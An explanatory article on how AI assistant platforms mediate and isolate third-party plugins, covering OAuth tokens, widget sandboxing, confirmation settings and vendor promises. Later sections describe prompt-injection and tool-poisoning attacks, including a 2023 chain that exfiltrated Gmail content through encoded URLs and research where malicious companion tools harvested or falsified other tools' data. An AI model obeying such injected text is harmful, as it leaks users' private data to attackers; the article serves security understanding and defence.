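# Plugin isolation on AI assistant platforms, and direct API calls that bypass the platform

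## What does an assistant platform do between a user and a plugin?

A plugin is an extension, written by an outside developer, that an AI assistant can call during a conversation. Plugins let an assistant look up live flight prices, read a calendar, send a message or place an order, none of which a language model can do by itself because it only produces text. Companies have also offered the same basic idea as GPT actions, connectors and apps, and the word "plugin" covers them all.

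The platform is the software around the model, run by the same company that runs the assistant. It lists the available plugins, gives their descriptions to the model, sends out the model's requests and brings back the replies. Its position between user and plugin, called mediation, lets it check, limit, log or refuse what passes between them. Platform companies also promise users some degree of isolation, meaning that a plugin can read or affect only what it was given for its task. How far mediation and isolation hold depends on which machine does each part of the work and who controls that machine.

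OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers in March 2023. Its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins*, lists twelve first partners, including Expedia, Kayak, Slack and Zapier. The plugin store grew to 1,038 entries, according to *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI stopped users from installing new plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing plugin conversations on 9 April, according to its notice in the developer forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Plugins were replaced by GPT actions, which had a similar structure and let a customised version of ChatGPT call an outside service. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. OpenAI built its next kind of plugin, the "app", on MCP, as its *Build with the Apps SDK* explains. By 2026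 OpenAI was using the term "plugin" again. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Plugins*, dates the plugin system of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to 26 March, and Alpic, a software vendor, reports that existing ChatGPT apps moved into a "Plugins" section without resubmission. On 6 August OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and two smaller firms published a shared packaging format, which six products supported at launch, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Plugins 1.0*.

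"Plugin" has a slightly broader meaning now than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes a plugin as a package that can hold "skills" (written instructions for the model), a connection to a server, or both. A plugin made only of skills has no server for an outsider to call, but its text still reaches the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has a calendar plugin and a travel plugin, made by unrelated companies. The user asks for a flight to Lisbon that fits around next week's meetings.

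Some of the platform's work happens before the user types anything. When the user enables a plugin, the platform copies the plugin's description and list of operations into the model's context. The context is the text the model works from at a given moment: the conversation so far, the platform's instructions, the plugin descriptions and whatever the plugins have sent back. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces a simplified version of what Kayak supplied for its travel plugin in June 2023. The description was one sentence about searching for flights, stays and rental cars. One of the operations was a flight search. Its inputs included the place of departure, with a note that the plugin would approximate it if the model left it out.

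When the request arrives, the model matches it against the plugin descriptions in its context. The choice of flight depends on the user's meetings, so the model starts with the calendar plugin. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, such as listing events from Monday to Friday. The platform sends the call over the internet to the plugin's back end, the server that does the plugin's work and usually belongs to the developer. The back end looks up the events and returns them as structured data, which the platform adds to the context.

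With next week's meetings now in its context, the model writes a second tool call, to the travel plugin, with a departure city, a destination and a range of dates. The model decides what goes into those fields. It could send only "Tuesday after 15:00", which is all that a flight search requires, or it could add that the user is seeing a lawyer on Tuesday at two, which would reveal the appointment to the travel company. The developer rules in OpenAI's *Plugins* favour sending less, since they require inputs to relate directly to the tool's purpose and bar plugins from requesting the full conversation history. The platform can also supply details that the user never typed, such as the user's country and state, an example Iqbal and colleagues take from OpenAI's 2023 documentation.

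The travel back end searches for flights and returns a list, which the model compares with the meetings before writing an answer. If the user then asks to book a flight, the model makes another tool call, and this one spends money. In 2023 OpenAI required plugins to include a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data. Iqbal and colleagues doubted that OpenAI fully enforced its rules for plugins, but they relied on anecdotes found online and the experience of some developers, which is weak evidence about the whole plugin store.

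Outsiders cannot see inside ChatGPT, so this account relies on OpenAI's documentation and external tests. Yan and colleagues built a small plugin, logged each request that reached its server, and captured the network traffic as they used it. The workflow they reconstructed follows the same order as this account. For a question about the weather in New York on 7 June, ChatGPT picks a weather plugin by its description, extracts the place and date, sends them to the plugin, and rewrites the returned data as a sentence.

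The sequence has barely changed since 2023. *MCP server*, in OpenAI's current documentation, lists four steps: the client discovers which tools a server offers, the model selects one and supplies inputs, the server validates the request and does the work, and the model uses the result. MCP calls the platform the "host" and the back end an "MCP server". The main change is in the first step, where the platform now gets the list of tools from the server instead of reading it from a specification file, as it did in 2023.

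### The manifest and the access token

For the original ChatGPT plugins, the platform found that specification through the manifest, a short file that describes what the plugin does, where its interface is and how to authenticate. OpenAI's launch post includes a sample for an imaginary to-do list plugin. These are three of its fields:

```json
{
  "name_for_model": "todo_manager",
  "description_for_model": "An app for managing a user's TODOs",
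  "auth": { "type": "none" }
}
```

The second field is the text that goes into the model's context. The full sample has a separate description for human readers, so the text a user sees in the store can differ from the text the model receives. Other fields give the address of the specification, a logo, a contact address and a link to legal information. OpenAI required developers to put the file on the same domain as their interface, at the same path for every plugin, so that the platform could find it.

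The `auth` field sets what a caller must present before the back end will serve it. In a master's thesis, *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, Ren (2024) distinguishes three main values. With "none", the value in the sample, the back end requires no credential. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, which is the same for everyone. It would be a poor choice for the calendar plugin, because the back end could not reliably determine whose events to return or whether the caller had a right to them.

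Another option was a bearer token, a string that gives anyone who presents it access to the interface. Some developers wanted a shared secret of this kind so that their server would recognise OpenAI as the caller, though it would not have identified the individual user. It was also not easy to set up. In *Service level authentication*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wants a plugin to answer only ChatGPT quotes the documentation on client secrets, then admits they don't know how to start the procedure.

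The remaining option, OAuth, is the one that suits a calendar. OAuth is a standard by which a user lets one service act for them at another without handing over a password. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes the present version of the flow. Applied to the example, it goes like this:

1. The model calls the calendar plugin for the first time, and the platform sends the user to the sign-in page that the calendar company has chosen.
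2. The user signs in there and sees which scopes the platform is asking for. A scope is a named permission. OpenAI's examples are `files:read` and `files:write`; a calendar might have one scope for reading events and another for creating them.
3. If the user agrees, the platform receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, a string that it will present to the back end as proof of permission.
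4. The platform attaches the token to each later call. Before doing any work, the back end checks who issued the token, whether it is for this server, whether it has expired and which scopes it carries.

OpenAI says developers must treat each incoming token as untrusted and run the full set of checks themselves. ChatGPT obtains the token and sends it to the developer's server, but it cannot make the server check it.

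Using OAuth also doesn't determine how much a plugin may do. Ren reproduces the manifest of a real plugin for running snippets of code. Its developer had chosen OAuth but left the scope as an empty string. Under the OAuth standard, when the scope is blank, the sign-in server either applies a default set of permissions or refuses the request, so a reader of that manifest could not have told what a user was granting.

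Later products kept mostly the same authentication options. OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes an API key (a fixed secret string) or a separate OAuth sign-in for each user. Plugins for Microsoft's Copilot assistant can use OAuth, Microsoft's single sign-on, an API key for some plugins, or no authentication. The authentication information is now kept in a different place. A recent sample manifest from OpenAI contains a name, a version, a description and pointers to the plugin's skills and server configuration, but no `auth` field. An MCP server that requires sign-in now publishes its own metadata, including the address of the service that issues tokens.

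### Two boundaries

Sorting the steps of the Lisbon request by whose machines carry them out gives the following picture.

| Step | Whose machines |
|---|---|
| Copy both plugins' descriptions into the context | Platform |
| Choose the calendar plugin and write the tool call | Platform |
| Attach the user's access token and send the call | Platform |
| Check the token and look up next week's events | Calendar developer |
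| Add the events to the context and write the flight search | Platform |
| Check any credential and search for flights | Travel developer |
| Compare flights with meetings and write the answer | Platform |

The plugins' code runs only in the two rows that belong to developers. Ren contrasts this with browser extensions, which run on the user's computer. Chrome can therefore put each extension in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts its access to user data and to other extensions. ChatGPT cannot do this to code on a server that somebody else owns. Some plugin code does run elsewhere. OpenAI ran its 2023 code interpreter plugin in a sandbox with no internet access, some MCP servers run on the user's device, and a plugin can supply a widget, a small interface that ChatGPT displays in a frame beside the conversation. The calendar and travel plugins, though, do their main work on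 servers that the platform does not control.

Isolating a plugin therefore requires two boundaries. One lies inside the assistant, between the plugin and everything else in the context. The travel company's code receives only the inputs of its own tool calls, so it cannot read the user's meetings. But the plugin's description and results are in the same context as the meetings, and if they contain an instruction, the model may follow it. This problem is known as prompt injection. OpenAI knew of the danger before launch because testers who attacked the system had found that plugins, if released without safeguards, could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection" and misuse the information they received.

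The other boundary is on the open internet, between the back end and unknown callers. The calendar back end is a web server that receives requests from ChatGPT over the same public network as requests from anyone else. A request from another client is a direct call, which skips all of the platform's steps. No model processes what the user asked for, no confirmation box appears, and OpenAI has no record of the call, so the back end's own checks are the only protection.

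Descriptions of the architecture tend to leave out this second boundary. Iqbal and colleagues write that the platform "mediates all interactions with the plugin", apart from a few such as signing in to the plugin's service. Ren describes a workflow in which the user and the plugin server never deal with each other directly. Both statements accurately describe the route an ordinary request takes, but they do not rule out others. Ren also reports an initial finding that clients could bypass the platform and interact with plugins through their interfaces.

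Responsibility divides along roughly the same line. Iqbal and colleagues describe a scheme in which the platform reviews plugins, provides the sign-in screens and decides when to start a plugin, while the developer hosts the back end and supports authentication of both the platform and the user. So even if OpenAI kept the two plugins perfectly separate inside ChatGPT, strangers could still access the calendar if its developer forgot to check tokens. Platform review also does not cover everything a user might connect. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains how users can add a server of their choice after acknowledging a risk warning, if account and workspace policies allow it.

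### The platform as a reference monitor

Computer security has long had a standard for components that stand between programs and the resources they use. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, other programs or devices against what the program's user may access. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test until they are confident it is correct. The requirement to check every access to every object is also called complete mediation.

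An assistant platform fits this description poorly, and direct calls are only part of the reason. They break the requirement that the check always run, at least if the platform is the only place where checking happens. The model also decides what to put in the flight search, using a context that includes text from the travel company, so an outsider has some influence over the mechanism that is supposed to restrain outsiders. And nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. Anderson already thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of 1972, which had more than 100,000 instructions. Other parts of a platform come closer to the standard. The code that attaches a token to a call, or holds a booking until the user confirms it, is ordinary software that engineers can keep short. But this code receives a well-formed request to a plugin that the user installed, and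 it has no simple way to check whether the request serves the user's purpose.

Security engineers call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program mistakenly uses one party's authority on behalf of another. The assistant is vulnerable to it because it holds the user's calendar token and also works from text that the travel company wrote. Suppose a line hidden in the flight results leads the model to fetch next month's appointments and include them in its next flight search. The token is valid and the calendar call comes from the platform, so a back end that verifies both will find nothing wrong. Back ends can have the same problem. An MCP server often holds its own credentials for another service, such as GitHub or Slack. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found this arrangement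 in 81 of the 119 servers they could test. An attacker who gets such a server to accept an unauthorized caller may be able to use the account behind it without contacting the assistant.

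## What isolation do platforms promise?

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which the company revised in June for businesses whose staff use ChatGPT, is the fullest account of what OpenAI promises about ChatGPT plugins. OpenAI uses the word "app" for a plugin that connects to an outside service. Its promises cover the data a plugin receives, the user's access tokens, the widgets that plugins display and the actions they can take. Most have exceptions, some in the whitepaper and others in OpenAI's help pages and developer guide. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise similar protection on some of these points and much less on others.

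### What a plugin receives

According to OpenAI, a plugin gets "only the information included in the specific outbound request" that ChatGPT generates for the user's task. ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI says plugins have no separate store or continuing feed of those memories.

This promise limits the route by which data can reach a plugin, but not what the model puts in the request. If ChatGPT mentioned the lawyer in the Lisbon flight search, OpenAI would still have kept the promise. OpenAI's wording for custom plugins also allows this, since they are not designed to receive the full conversation history "unless explicitly included in a specific tool call".

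OpenAI's help pages give a better idea of what a request can contain. *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may share relevant conversation content with a plugin and, if Memory is on, relevant memories too. *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives two examples involving the design service Canva. A user who asks Canva to turn "these ideas" into a presentation may get one that uses names or taglines from earlier in the conversation. A user who asks for a flyer "for my business" may get one about dog walking, because ChatGPT remembered what the business was. Most people would probably want both results.

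The two accounts are not fully consistent. According to the help page, Canva "may access and use" the context, which sounds as though the plugin reads the conversation itself. Most likely, ChatGPT selects the context and writes it into the request, since the whitepaper describes memory as something that can help ChatGPT construct a useful request. OpenAI does not define "relevant" in either place, so in practice the model determines what is relevant each time it writes a call.

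Plugins receive some data that the model doesn't write. OpenAI lists the user's IP address, device or browser details, language, time zone and approximate location, which can include approximate latitude and longitude. Plugins get a more precise device location only if the user turns that on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar principle. *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server "should not be able to read the whole conversation" or see into other servers. The document is part of the protocol version dated 28 July, the latest according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. The host, or platform, creates a separate client for each server, and that client communicates with no other server. The host keeps the full conversation history and is supposed to pass on only the context that a server needs.

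So the calendar server and the travel server would never exchange a message directly. But the host's listed duties also include "context aggregation across clients", which brings next week's meetings and the flight results to the same model. Keeping the connections apart doesn't stop the model from copying a meeting from one server's results into a request to the other. A server can also reply that it needs more input to finish, such as text from the host's model. That request also goes through the host, so the outcome depends on how carefully the host handles it, which a specification can't guarantee.

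Microsoft and Google are more direct about how widely a request can draw on the user's data, though their statements are disclosures more than promises of isolation. Microsoft tells developers that when Microsoft 365 Copilot calls a plugin, which it terms an "agent", Copilot generates a query from the user's prompt, the conversation history and data that the user can access in Microsoft 365, which could include a lot of email. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that Gemini shares necessary information with third parties to complete a task, and that this may include data from the user's connected apps. For example, Gemini could pass a calendar entry to a travel company if the task required it. Google also warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

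Anthropic's Software Directory Policy places the limit on the developer. A plugin listed in Anthropic's directory may collect only the data from the user's context that it needs to do its job, and may not keep extra conversation data, even for logging. It must not query Claude's memory, chat history, conversation summaries or the user's files. The policy also bars plugins from pushing Claude to call other tools, or interfering with its use of them, unless the user asked for that.

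### Access tokens

OpenAI promises that access tokens never enter the model's context. The platform encrypts the credentials it stores and uses them to obtain a short-lived access token when a call needs one. It keeps that token in memory during the call and discards it almost immediately afterwards. An attacker using prompt injection can't simply tell the model to repeat the token, because the token isn't in its context. OpenAI claims only that this "minimizes" the possibility of theft, which seems fair.

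This promise is one of the firmer ones because ordinary software, not the model, handles the token. It protects against theft but does little about the confused deputy problem, since the platform will still attach a valid token to a misled model's call. It also covers only the credentials that OpenAI manages. In *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, OpenAI tells them to avoid putting secrets or tokens in the data they pass to their own widgets.

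Anthropic keeps the credentials for remote plugins, which it calls connectors, in an encrypted "token vault". Extensions that run on the user's own computer store theirs on that computer. Anthropic says that a token carries only the permissions the user granted, but also that Claude may request more than a plugin needs. If a plugin does not advertise the scopes it requires, Claude requests those that the plugin's sign-in server publishes, which may be broader. For example, a calendar plugin that only needs to read events could also get permission to delete them if its developer did not specify the required scopes.

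### Widgets

A widget's code runs inside the ChatGPT window, so it needs different safeguards than code on a remote server does. ChatGPT displays each widget in an isolated iframe, which is a web page embedded in another page. Browsers keep pages from different sites apart, so a script in the iframe can't read the conversation around it. OpenAI also blocks some browser functions, including clipboard access.

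The other protection is a content security policy, a list of addresses that accompanies a web page. The browser compares the page's network requests with the list and refuses those that don't match. For the travel plugin's widget, the list might look like this (the addresses are invented):

```json
"csp": {
  "connectDomains": ["https://api.flights.example"],
  "resourceDomains": ["https://images.flights.example"],
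  "frameDomains": ["https://booking.flights.example"]
}
```

The first entry controls which addresses the widget's code may send data to or fetch it from. The second covers resources such as images, and the third names other pages the widget may embed. If a malicious script got into the widget and tried to send the user's flight choices to any other address, the browser would block the request. By default, a widget can communicate only with the MCP endpoints its developer has declared. Wider access requires OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI can later withdraw.

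The third entry also introduces the first exception. The widget's policy determines whether the booking page may load, but once loaded, the page follows its own policy. OpenAI states that the widget's lists do not restrict network requests made inside an embedded page, so the booking page could contact an advertising company that the widget could not reach. Embedding is off by default, and OpenAI sets requirements for domain ownership, justification and review.

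A broader exception is the back end, because a content security policy works in the user's browser and the travel company's server receives the flight search anyway. OpenAI acknowledges that server-side code has no network restrictions beyond those of the developer's hosting environment, so the travel company could forward every search to a data broker without involving the browser. Widget sandboxing therefore protects much better against a careless or compromised widget than against a dishonest developer.

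The frame stops a widget from reading the conversation, but the widget can still add to it by sending information to the model. OpenAI calls one such message a "whisper". It might report that the user has selected a filter or finished a step, and it doesn't appear as a visible turn in the conversation. A whisper can't carry out an action or retrieve workspace data, because the model would have to make a tool call for that, with the usual checks. OpenAI treats the whisper's text as untrusted input.

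Other platforms use the same basic technique. Microsoft Copilot displays plugin interfaces in a sandboxed iframe and gives each MCP server its own host address for widgets (Microsoft, 2026). Browsers should therefore treat two developers' widgets as separate sites. In Claude, whether a widget can embed other websites depends partly on how closely Anthropic has reviewed the plugin.

### Confirmations and administrator controls

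A write action creates, changes or deletes something in another service, or sends something from it. OpenAI states that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before any external write action. Two pages later in the same whitepaper, it describes settings under which ChatGPT asks only before important or potentially sensitive actions, or allows broader use than that. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels:

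- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading information or making changes.
- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT approves low-risk actions by itself, and may ask about or refuse riskier ones.
- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT carries out supported actions with no further approval prompts.

The whitepaper's promise fully holds only at the first two levels. OpenAI restricts the last level by leaving it out of the standard menus for a whole account or workspace, although it may be available for a single plugin or connected account. Financial trades have stricter rules, because each one needs its own confirmation in a flow that the financial provider controls. Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by excluding plugins that transfer money or execute financial transactions from its directory, unless it has agreed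 otherwise in writing.

Requiring confirmation for write actions is a reasonable defence against unwanted bookings and deleted files, but a weaker one against leaks, because a request can reveal information without changing anything. The flight search is a read action, so with "Allow read actions" selected, ChatGPT could send it without asking, including the mention of the lawyer. OpenAI lists sharing sensitive personal information among the things that may need additional review, but ChatGPT would have to recognise that a particular flight search contains such information.

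Claude and Gemini also ask for approval and let users waive it. Gemini users can choose "Don't allow", "Always allow", or approval for one occasion or one chat. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* advises users to click "Allow always" only for a server and tool they would trust to run unsupervised. Claude's Research feature, which searches through many sources to answer a question, can call plugin tools without further approval. Anthropic recommends that, before using Research, users disable any tools that can write to other services.

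OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* explains how company administrators can also allow a plugin's read actions, its write actions or, where the plugin supports it, individual actions. They can choose in advance whether to accept all actions that a developer adds later, only read actions, or none. Choosing none leaves existing actions on. According to the whitepaper, selecting all of a plugin's read actions also preselects a setting that enables future read actions automatically, so it's worth checking that setting.

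These switches don't cover every case. Some plugins offer no control over individual actions. Workspace Agents, which are assistants that a company's staff can build in ChatGPT, follow the settings their builders chose. If a plugin contains only skills and an administrator has enabled it for the workspace, eligible members can still use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

The controls for custom MCP connections in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor, so OpenAI tells companies to manage the two separately. Codex plugins can also include hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt or before the model uses a tool. The promise about outbound requests is not much help here, because a hook is plugin code running within the coding agent's own workflow. OpenAI advises reviewing which commands the hooks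 start, which credentials they need and which network addresses they contact. Administrators can also enforce settings for Codex's sandbox and for approvals.

### Plugins that the platform has not reviewed

OpenAI does not vet or certify custom MCP plugins. It applies some automatic protections, including blocking known malicious domains, screening text from the server and monitoring tool calls. But it tells companies to treat any data sent to a custom back end as shared externally. This applies even if a company has arranged for its ChatGPT data to stay in one region, because that arrangement does not cover third-party servers.

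Google goes further and says it "does not control, monitor or secure" custom MCP servers. It warns that connecting one may expose the user's data, passwords, devices and accounts to unauthorised access.

The amount of review by the platform also varies between plugins. Anthropic scans each plugin submitted to its directory and by default labels it "Community", meaning nobody has reviewed it in depth. Some plugins later get a closer review, in which reviewers test each tool, and receive the label "Verified". Anthropic says this review is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. A plugin that a user adds by its address is labeled "Custom" and gets no review.

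According to Anthropic, if a custom plugin's address is on a domain that matches a service in the directory, Claude displays that service's name and branding instead of the "Custom" label. This is convenient for a company with its own address at a well-known provider, but it means that a familiar logo doesn't prove Anthropic has reviewed the server behind it.

### Code, design and policy

The table sets these promises side by side. The rows refer to ChatGPT unless they name something else.

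| Boundary | Promised protection | Who enforces it | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the conversation and a plugin | The plugin gets only the outbound request | The platform controls the route; the model chooses most of the contents | Relevant conversation content and memories can go into the request |
| Between two MCP servers | Neither can see into the other | The host | The host combines context from both |
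| Between access tokens and the model | Tokens stay out of prompts | The platform's code | Developers must keep secrets out of their own widget data |
| Between a widget and everything else | Isolated frame; approved addresses only | The user's browser | Embedded pages follow their own policy |
| Between a back end and the internet | None from the platform | The developer's hosting environment | Server-side code has no network limits from the platform |
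| Before a write action | The user confirms | The platform's code, following its settings | Two permission levels skip some or all prompts |
| Around a company's workspace | Administrators switch actions on and off | The platform's code | Some plugins lack the switches; Codex has separate controls |
| Around a custom MCP server | Screening and monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI does not vet the server, and data sent to it counts as external sharing |
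| Around Claude's memory, chats and files | Plugins must not query them | Anthropic's reviewers | Custom plugins get no review |

Code enforces the frame around a widget, the separation of tokens from prompts and the administrator's switches. The code can have bugs, but it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, and persuasive text in the context doesn't change what it does. A confirmation prompt is similar once it appears, but whether it appears can depend on a judgement about risk, and the user may approve the action without thinking about it.

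Other promises describe intentions. OpenAI writes that plugins "are designed to" send only minimal information in whispers, and that it "expects" developers to comply with its policies. Neither statement identifies a mechanism that would prevent a developer from doing otherwise. OpenAI can disable an offending plugin, but only after someone notices the problem.

Anthropic limits data collection through policy, and the limits also appear in the review criteria it gives developers. Reviewers can catch some violations. If a weather plugin had an input called "conversation summary", they could see it in the tool's description and reject the plugin. They can't similarly see what happens to data on the developer's server, and the developer might add the input after the review.

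Restrictions on the contents of a request are the hardest to enforce. Companies can limit the values of some inputs, for example by allowing email only to approved domains, but a search field has to accept a wide range of text to be useful. OpenAI trains its models to favour trusted instructions over untrusted ones and monitors for attacks, but it tells administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection. Microsoft advises that developers who must use untrusted data should design for the possibility of a breach and should not let the plugin perform sensitive operations unless a person is closely involved.

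## How can one plugin reach another plugin's data?

The calendar company and the travel company in the Lisbon example run separate servers, but the assistant brings information from both into one context. If the model writes a calendar entry into a flight search, the travel company receives that entry without contacting the calendar server.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in agents, which are programs that let a model call tools repeatedly until it finishes a task. An agent keeps one list of instructions, tool descriptions, requests and results, and gives the whole list back to the model after each tool call. By the time the model writes the flight search, the list contains the travel plugin's description and all of next week's events, including any private notes.

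When a script runs several programs in a row, the operating system gives each program its own memory, and data moves between them only through an explicit channel such as a file. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's context, by contrast, to memory that every tool shares. The model has to select which parts of the context belong in the next call. It also has to distinguish information from instructions, which current models can't do reliably when both arrive as ordinary text.

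Data can cross from one plugin to another in several ways, and not all of them require an attacker.

### Asking for more than the task needs

The travel company can get calendar data by asking for it. Each operation in a plugin's specification lists its inputs, and each input can have a short description that the model reads. Suppose the flight search has an optional input for the traveller's other commitments, and the developer's description says it will help avoid clashes. The model has the week's events in its context and the request sounds sensible, so it may put all the events in that input.

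Even a well-meaning developer could cause accidental oversharing with a vague "notes" field. The model might include the appointment with the lawyer as useful background, and it could end up in the travel company's logs. A malicious developer would use the same field deliberately, and the platform might not be able to tell the two cases apart from the request alone.

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a tool designed to obtain the user's current address. It is presented as a location check to run before another tool searches for the nearest airport. Its one input looks ordinary, but the input's description, which sits in a different part of the code, also requests the address. A reviewer who read only the tool's main description would have missed this request. In their experiments, the tool received the address whenever the agent had it in its context. The developer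 can also load a description from a remote server when the tool starts, so the model may read text that differs from what a reviewer approved.

### Changing how the model uses other plugins

A plugin's description is in the model's context even when the model is using a different plugin, so it can influence calls to that plugin too. The travel company might add a second tool, described as converting calendar events into the format its flight search needs. After fetching the week's events, the model may pass them all to the converter, because the description makes this look like a normal step in the task.

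Li and colleagues call this hijacking the agent's control flow, meaning the order in which it runs its tools. A malicious tool can get called before its target if it is presented as preparing the target's input, or afterwards if it is presented as checking the output. A tool that runs first can detect what the user is looking for and change what the target receives. A tool that runs afterwards can collect the target's results, or alter them before the user sees them. One of the researchers' tools was presented as validating share prices but raised them by 10%.

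A tool that offers to check or convert data doesn't look suspicious, since honest developers make such tools too. The model may also call a tool it doesn't need. Li, Liao and Cui found in a 2025 version of *Les Dissonances* that GPT-4o tended to call a tool that offered to look up the stock-market symbols of well-known companies, even though it could give them without the tool.

A plugin's description can steer the model harmfully even if the model never calls that plugin. *Think Twice Before You Act* calls this "cross-tool description poisoning". In the Lisbon example, text in the travel plugin's description could lead the model to fetch three months of events instead of one week. The extra events would then be in the context when the model wrote its next flight search.

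### Instructions from outside

A stranger can also start the process through prompt injection, even if both plugin developers are honest. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a traveller's review, which the travel server returns with the flight results. The model may then request appointments from the calendar plugin that have nothing to do with the trip.

The stranger still needs a way to receive the appointments. If the model puts them in another flight search, they go only to the travel company. The attack becomes much more useful to the stranger if the user also has a plugin that can open any web address. The model can then open a page on the stranger's website with the appointments written into the address, and the stranger can read them in the site's logs. So the safety of a calendar plugin depends partly on which other plugins the user has switched on.

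### The first attacks on ChatGPT plugins

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated this kind of chain with real ChatGPT plugins in May 2023. Willison describes the steps in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages, opened a page containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT then used the plugin from Zapier, which connects online services, to find the latest email in the user's Gmail account. It summarised the email in 20 words, encoded the summary, attached it to a web address and opened that address with WebPilot.

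Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery. In that older attack, a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. His account on Embrace the Red, *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, presents the Zapier case as the first exploitable one found in the wild, meaning that he found the weakness in plugins people were using, not that criminals were exploiting it.

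In the browser version of this attack, the browser normally stops the malicious site from reading the other site's reply, so the attacker mostly tries to change something, such as a password. ChatGPT instead puts the reply into the context, where it can go into later calls. The plugin version therefore also puts data at risk of being read, as Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out. ChatGPT's current "Allow read actions" setting leaves the same risk.

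The Chat with Code plugin let ChatGPT work in a user's account on GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger showed that a web page could use the plugin to create repositories, steal private code and make every private repository public. The attack required only that the user had both WebPilot and Chat with Code enabled and asked ChatGPT to read the page.

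Zapier responded by adding a step in which the user approves each request on its website. This is a strong fix for Zapier's own plugin, since text in the context can't give the approval. But Saif, in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that this approach made the user experience worse and asked other plugin developers whether they had found a middle ground. OpenAI removed Chat with Code from its store and gave developers more guidance on asking users for confirmation. These measures dealt with particular plugins and actions, but ChatGPT still put the web page and the email in the same context.

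### What ordinary plugins could collect

Rehberger had looked for plugins he could attack. Iqbal and colleagues examined the store more systematically in summer 2023, starting with the 268 plugins available on 6 June. They read each plugin's manifest and specification, and listed what it did and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried it in ChatGPT.

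The resulting taxonomy groups possible attacks by the attacker's goal and by who attacks whom among users, plugins and the platform. The researchers revised it whenever studying a real plugin led them to a new attack or ruled out one they had imagined. One example was AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, whose own description included an instruction for ChatGPT to reply in English. Although no data leaked, ChatGPT followed the instruction for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin.

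Iqbal and colleagues call their findings "risks" because they could not assume bad intentions. A plugin might collect too much data because of a bug, a badly defined interface or careless privacy practices. The researchers established that plugins on the store could harm users in these ways, but they did not try to show that any developer was stealing data.

In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured ordinary data collection by GPT actions, the successors to the original plugins. They used a language model to classify the data requested in the actions' specifications. Some actions collected passwords, although OpenAI prohibited this. Others, including advertising and analytics services, appeared in several customised versions of ChatGPT, so their operators could track a user across them.

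They also found that when one customised ChatGPT contains several actions, each action could be exposed to data that the user had supplied for the others. This exposure was up to 9.5 times greater than for an action by itself. The figure comes from reading specifications, so it measures the data within an action's reach, not the data that ChatGPT actually sent. Users had little chance of finding out which data was actually sent, because only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

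### Tests with 66 open-source tools

Li and colleagues measured actual attacks rather than potential ones, though not on ChatGPT. They tested tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two open-source frameworks for building agents. Of the 281 tools they collected, they were able to run 66. They left out tools that required paid accounts or a complicated setup, such as an online shop, so the sample leans towards searches, files, weather and financial data.

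None of the 66 target tools was malicious. For each one, a program called Chord used GPT-4o to invent a malicious companion tool, with separate versions to run before and after the target. Chord then gave an agent five different user requests that called for the target. If the agent used the companion for fewer than three of them, Chord could rewrite the companion's description and try again. When this hijacking worked, Chord tested whether the companion could collect data ("harvesting") or falsify the target's input or output ("polluting").

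The researchers counted a target as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one of five rounds. Adding up their results for the two frameworks gives these totals:

| Attack | Companion runs before the target | Companion runs after the target | Either position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 47 of 66 | 35 of 66 | 50 of 66 |
| Harvesting | 45 of 66 | 31 of 66 | 48 of 66 |
| Polluting | 35 of 66 | 25 of 66 | 45 of 66 |

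The total of 48 for harvesting includes companions that run before the target has returned any results. These companions can still get the user's search terms, a file path or an address that is already in the context. That is a leak, but the figure of 31 is a closer measure of whether one plugin can take what another plugin returned.

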